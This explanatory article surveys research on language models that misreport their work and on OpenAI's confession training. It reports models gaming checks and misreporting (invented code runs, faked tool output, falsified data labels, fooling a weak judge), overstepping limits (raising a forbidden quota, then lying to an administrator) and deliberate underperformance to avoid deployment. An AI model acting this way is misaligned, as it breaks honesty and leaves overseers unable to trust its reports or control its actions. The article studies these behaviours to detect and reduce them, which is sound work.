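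The number that o3 had presented as prime was divisible by 3. When the user pointed this out, o3 wrote that it had generated a real prime but copied it incorrectly, and that it couldn't recover the prime because it had already closed the interpreter. In other conversations, o3 wrote that it had run code on a laptop "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the results into its answer. The researchers found this laptop claim in 71 transcripts and counted 352 cases in which o3 gave detailed justifications for code that it had supposedly run.

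To collect conversations on this scale, Transluce built an investigator agent from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent received a description of the behaviour to look for, then played a user over several turns and questioned the model about its claims. Automated classifiers labelled the conversations, and the researchers sorted them with Docent, their software for exploring transcripts. They found that OpenAI's reasoning models, including o1 and o3-mini, falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did. Because the investigator was trying to draw out false claims, its results measure how easily a model makes them under questioning, and ordinary users may see them at a very different rate.

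OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* also reports that o3 hallucinated on 33% of a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. It also answered more of them correctly, 59% against 47%. OpenAI wrote that o3 tended to make more claims, both true and false, and that the company didn't yet know why.

In a test by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates models for deception, a model gave a false account of something it had actually done. The model had 100 computing credits, too few for its task, and was told not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500. When an administrator asked about the unusual usage, the model said it had stayed within the original limit and invented another explanation for its success. Apollo had strongly urged the model to pursue its goal, so this too was a test of what the model could do under pressure.

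### Competing explanations

Transluce suggested blind guessing as one of two ways that an outcome-only reward could lead a model to claim it ran code when it hadn't. If a model gets no reward for admitting that a task is impossible, it learns to attempt the task anyway, and one way to do that is to give an answer based on a made-up computation.

Pretending to use a tool may also improve accuracy. A model that writes out a program and its expected output has to work through the calculation in some detail, which can help even if no program runs. Suppose that five of the eight responses in a GRPO group pretend to run code and four of those five are correct, while only one of the other three is correct. The group average is 0.625, so the advantages of the five responses that pretend to run code add up to +0.875 and those of the others to −0.875. Training then makes pretending to run code more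 common. The model gives better answers during training, but it may also become less reliable about which tools it has.

Transluce also considered causes unrelated to this reward. OpenAI's reasoning models lost access to their hidden chain of thought after each reply, so when a user asked o3 how it had found a number, it had to either make up an answer or say that it could no longer see its earlier reasoning. Training on human feedback could also have taught o3 to make things up, since raters can't easily check whether a model ran a program and may prefer a confident account. The test conditions were also unfamiliar, because OpenAI had trained o3 to use tools while reasoning and Transluce tested it without them.

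Each explanation suggests a different experiment:

| Possible cause of invented code runs | An experiment that could isolate it |
|---|---|
| Guessing earns more than admitting failure | Train a second model that also earns reward for saying that it lacks a tool |
| Imagined runs improve accuracy | Penalize imagined runs during training and see whether accuracy falls |
| The earlier reasoning is missing | Ask the same follow-up questions with that reasoning still in view |
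| Human raters prefer confident accounts | Test the model before and after training on human feedback |
| The model expects to have tools | Repeat the questions with a working code tool |

Transluce's researchers didn't isolate any of these causes, because they had only finished models, which differed in many ways besides their rewards. Missing reasoning can account for excuses later in a conversation, but it doesn't explain why a model would claim in its first reply to have run code. Human feedback alone doesn't explain why the reasoning models did worse than the GPT models, because OpenAI used human feedback for both. Several causes may have acted together. For example, outcome rewards may have produced the first false claim, and the missing reasoning may have produced the excuses.

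### Motivated reasoning

A model can also give a false account of why it did something. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) tested whether training could produce motivated reasoning, in which a model starts from a preferred conclusion and looks for arguments to support it. Motivated reasoning differs from unfaithful reasoning because a model could settle on an answer because of a bad argument and report that argument accurately.

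The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in five settings. In one, it received more reward for complying more fully with harmful requests from HarmBench, as rated by another copy of the model. In the other four, it advised on a choice between a safe and a risky option or between an immediate and a delayed benefit. Each of these settings favoured a different one of the four options, and the model scored 1 for recommending it and 0 otherwise. These scores included a small penalty for bad formatting but did not depend on the quality of the reasoning. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and the researchers trained it to favour the highest-scoring response and avoid the lowest-scoring one.

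Howe and Carroll then gave the trained models a "constitution", a list of principles that required the opposite behaviour. As training continued, the models followed these principles less and less, and increasingly argued that their choices satisfied them. One model wrote that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and so raise awareness of racism. Another chose an immediate reward despite a principle favouring long-term value, and wrote that it might not even need the delayed reward in a year.

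A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 for fully genuine to 5 for fully motivated. The average rating rose steadily during training. To check the judge, one of the two researchers rated 50 responses from a late round of one setting. The ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. When the researchers reduced the scale to two classes, agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. The check was limited to one setting and one rater, who knew what the study was about. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once and reported no error bars.

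The prompt may have encouraged motivated reasoning. In the four advice settings, the researchers told the model to state what it thought the right answer was before working through the principles, which encourages it to justify that answer afterwards. When they told the models only to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly. Some increase was also inevitable, because a model that follows the principles has no violation to justify. But the models could have openly acknowledged their violations, and they mostly argued that they had complied.

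The arguments misled a small monitor, an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B. It often flagged a violation when given only the principles and the final answer, then approved the same answer when also given the reasoning. These reversals increased during training. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made this mistake on at most two of about 60 test cases.

The experiment rewarded chosen behaviours rather than correct answers, so it is only an analogy for outcome-only reward. In both cases, the score depends on the conclusion and not on how the model defends it. When later instructions conflict with a conclusion that training has favoured, the model may change its arguments more readily than its conclusion. To test this for outcome-only reward, researchers would need to reward a model only for correct answers and then ask it to justify answers that it reached by a forbidden shortcut.

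### Misreported work in 2026

Newer models still give false accounts of their work, although much less often in some tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes almost the same failure that Transluce had found. When a request needed a tool that earlier Claude models didn't have, they often wrote out a fake call to the tool and a fake result, as if a shell or database had responded. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided inventing anything on 26.0% of such requests and Mythos Preview on 84.8%. Mythos Preview typically said it lacked the tool and suggested an alternative.

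Coding agents also misdescribe real work. Digital Applied (2026), in an article on Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6%, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions, in which Mythos 5 still skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Anthropic reports that a later version, Mythos 5.1, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, as it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

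Before releasing a model, OpenAI estimates how often it will misrepresent its work by taking real conversations, having the model write a new final reply to each, and labelling the results automatically. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) applied this method to deceptive behaviour as well as disallowed content. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used it to predict that, in ChatGPT, GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, and conceal uncertainty about 10% less often. OpenAI made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, so the differences, especially the smaller one, could be due to chance.

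When OpenAI's staff used GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent, they sometimes saw it cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. In one case, it edited a research draft to say an equation had been "computed and verified", although its reasoning indicated that this was false. When someone challenged the claim, the model found that its script had set the result to the expected value, and that the integral it cited had never produced that value. OpenAI suspects that greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings is part of the problem, and it saw stronger effects when the instructions emphasized persistence. It describes the overall rates as low.

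A model can give a false report without planning to mislead. In tests with unreliable tools, GPT-5.6 Sol often noted in its reasoning that a tool was unavailable, and either treated the failure as temporary or planned to disclose it. Its final response then presented unverified work as complete. Before giving a false report, GPT-5.5 more often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though it had made the changes.

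GPT-6 Astra did better on several of these tests. OpenAI chose coding tasks that tended to provoke false claims about what the model had done, what it had checked or which tools it could use, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't working, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions against deception that its products include.

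Apollo tested Astra in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or failed to correct them. Apollo doesn't regard the low rate as strong evidence about how Astra behaves elsewhere, partly because Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. At the highest reasoning setting, it did so in about half of Apollo's samples.

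None of this evidence isolates the effect of outcome-only rewards, because the developers haven't published their full reward schemes and successive models differ in data, size and methods. OpenAI says its training penalizes cheating. The large drops do show that capable reasoning models can misreport their work less often than their predecessors did.

### A separate reward for confessing

Howe and Carroll warn that penalizing untrustworthy reasoning can teach a model to conceal the problem, so subtracting points for every lie that a grader detects may not fix false reports. *How confessions can keep language models honest*, published by OpenAI in December 2025, presents a method in which the model loses no reward for admitting a violation.

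After the model answers the user as usual, it receives a request for a confession, a separate report about that answer. In the confession, the model lists the stated and implied instructions and goals that the answer should have satisfied. For each one, it says whether the answer complied and gives evidence. It also lists uncertainties and difficult judgement calls. A second reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score trains only the confession. Nothing the model confesses changes the score for the original answer.

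Suppose a model cheats on a coding test and gets 1 point for the answer. If the developer used one combined score and took back that point when the model admitted cheating, the model would score higher by staying silent. If the answer and the confession are scored separately, the model keeps the point for the answer and can earn another for an honest confession. This rewards confession but doesn't penalize cheating, so the training shouldn't by itself make the model cheat less.

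OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke violations, such as cheating, hallucination and deliberate underperformance. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of all its responses. If it had broken instructions in 30% of its responses, for example, it would have left about 15% of the violations unconfessed. According to OpenAI, most failures to confess involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model hadn't noticed. Confessions also worked when the model had answered without a chain of thought.

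In another experiment, OpenAI used the same weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was poor at counting, and the model learned to fool it by adding "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the judge became less accurate at spotting incorrect answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

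*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) compares confessions before and after a newer, improved round of this training. When the model had misbehaved, it became more likely to say that the behaviour had made it fail an objective, and less likely to say that it wasn't sure. When it had behaved well, its confessions changed little, since the original model rarely accused itself falsely. Results appeared to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, in which the model learns that a score above 50% will prevent its deployment. It often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid exceeding the threshold.

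### Whether the truth is easier to tell

Training against a judge that can make mistakes could also reward convincing lies. Barak and colleagues expect training to favor honesty because it is usually the easier way to satisfy the judge. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it earns more reward by cheating. Even if falsely denying this in the confession also has a 50% chance of success, the model does better to confess as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. The model can explain exactly how it cheated, and checking one specific admission is easier than searching a whole program for faults.

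A slightly fuller calculation includes the model's uncertainty about what it did. Let $q$ be the probability, given everything the model can tell, that it broke an instruction. Suppose the judge accepts accurate reports with probability $h$ and false ones with probability $l$, whether they admit a violation or deny one. Confessing earns $qh + (1-q)l$ on average and denying earns $ql + (1-q)h$, so the gain from confessing is

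$$(2q-1)(h-l)$$

If $q$ is 0.9, $h$ is 0.8 and $l$ is 0.5, the gain is 0.24. It can become negative in two ways. First, the model may think it probably complied, say with $q$ at 0.4. It should then deny the violation, and if it is wrong, the denial is an honest mistake. This matches OpenAI's explanation for most of the missed confessions. Second, $h$ may fall below $l$, say to 0.4. The gain at $q = 0.9$ is then −0.08, and training favours a lie even when the model has good reason to think it broke the rule.

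Random errors by the judge reduce the gap between $h$ and $l$, which slows learning but doesn't reverse it. Learning reverses if the judge consistently scores false reports higher than true ones. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a stand-in for a reward model, it gave higher scores to responses that hid the influence of a cue. A confession judge that similarly favors confident, tidy accounts could reward a model for denying what it did.

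The assumption is most plausible for facts that the judge can check. A judge that sees every tool call can easily reject a claim to have run code on a laptop, but one that sees only the final answer may have no basis for preferring the truth. Motives are even harder to check, because the record of a task may contain no evidence of them. The results on deliberate underperformance fit this pattern, since the model admitted its wrong answers more readily than its reason for giving them. But Barak and colleagues describe most of those cases as borderline, so they are weak evidence.

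The weak-judge experiment supports the assumption better, because one judge scored both the answers and the confessions, and the model learned to exploit it only in its answers. But the task made honesty easy, since anyone can count the words in a sentence after learning that the count is wrong. The researchers also didn't repeat the run without the confession reward, so some of the improvement in confessions may have come from the rest of the training.

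### Replications and criticism

An independent small-scale reproduction trained Qwen3-8B on a similar word-counting task. Its confessions became more honest over 100 training steps, while most of its answers still contained false word counts. The experiment scored the confessions with a program that counted the words correctly, so it didn't test whether confessions stay honest under a weak judge. The false counts also appeared before training, because the prompt told the model to write a count after each sentence.

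In the reproduction, most false confessions disappeared when the model had to number every word before confessing, so it had been wrong largely because it hadn't checked. In tests of Olmo 3, an open model with released copies from successive training stages, the ability to check improved considerably after RLVR. Training for correct answers might therefore make some self-reports more accurate, by making the model better at noticing its own mistakes. Confessions in the reproduction also stayed honest under a threat to reject failed answers, but an explicit order to claim full compliance, whatever the truth, reduced honest confessions to about 3% of the cases in which the model had failed.

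It is less clear that OpenAI's training made GPT-5 Thinking more honest. Before training, the model already confessed fairly well, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions when they examined its errors. If every confession in a group is already honest, the reward can only favour the more thorough ones. More thorough confessions are still useful, but a better test of honesty would start with a model that lies in its confessions.

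Researchers at Anthropic ran tests closer to this in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (2025). Training models to report their own deception raised their average honesty from 27% to 52% across five tests unlike the training data, three of which used models that the researchers had trained to lie. The researchers also tried to create a special block of text in which the model would always tell the truth, but the models told the same lies there as in their ordinary answers. No version with a specially trained block did better than a model trained to be more honest in general. This counts against the idea that a separate output will stay honest just because it is rewarded separately, though OpenAI used reinforcement learning on a much more capable model.

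A confession can also leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about, even if the model reports accurately on every instruction it lists. The chain of thought might have revealed that problem. Barak and colleagues gave confessions to a monitor used to detect the influence of hints and other factors. In many tests, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, but in some, confessions improved its results. They consider detecting cheating a fairer test, because a confession reports violations and following a hint often isn't a violation.

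A developer could also reward honest reports made before the model cheats. One proposal is to let the model report that a training test is flawed and, if a panel of judges confirms the flaw, give it slightly more than the score for passing, for example 1.1 points instead of 1. A model that could certainly pass by cheating would score higher on average by reporting the flaw only if the panel accepted its report more than 91% of the time. A larger bonus would lower that threshold, but it would also give the model more reason to make false reports, so the developer would have to penalize those as well.
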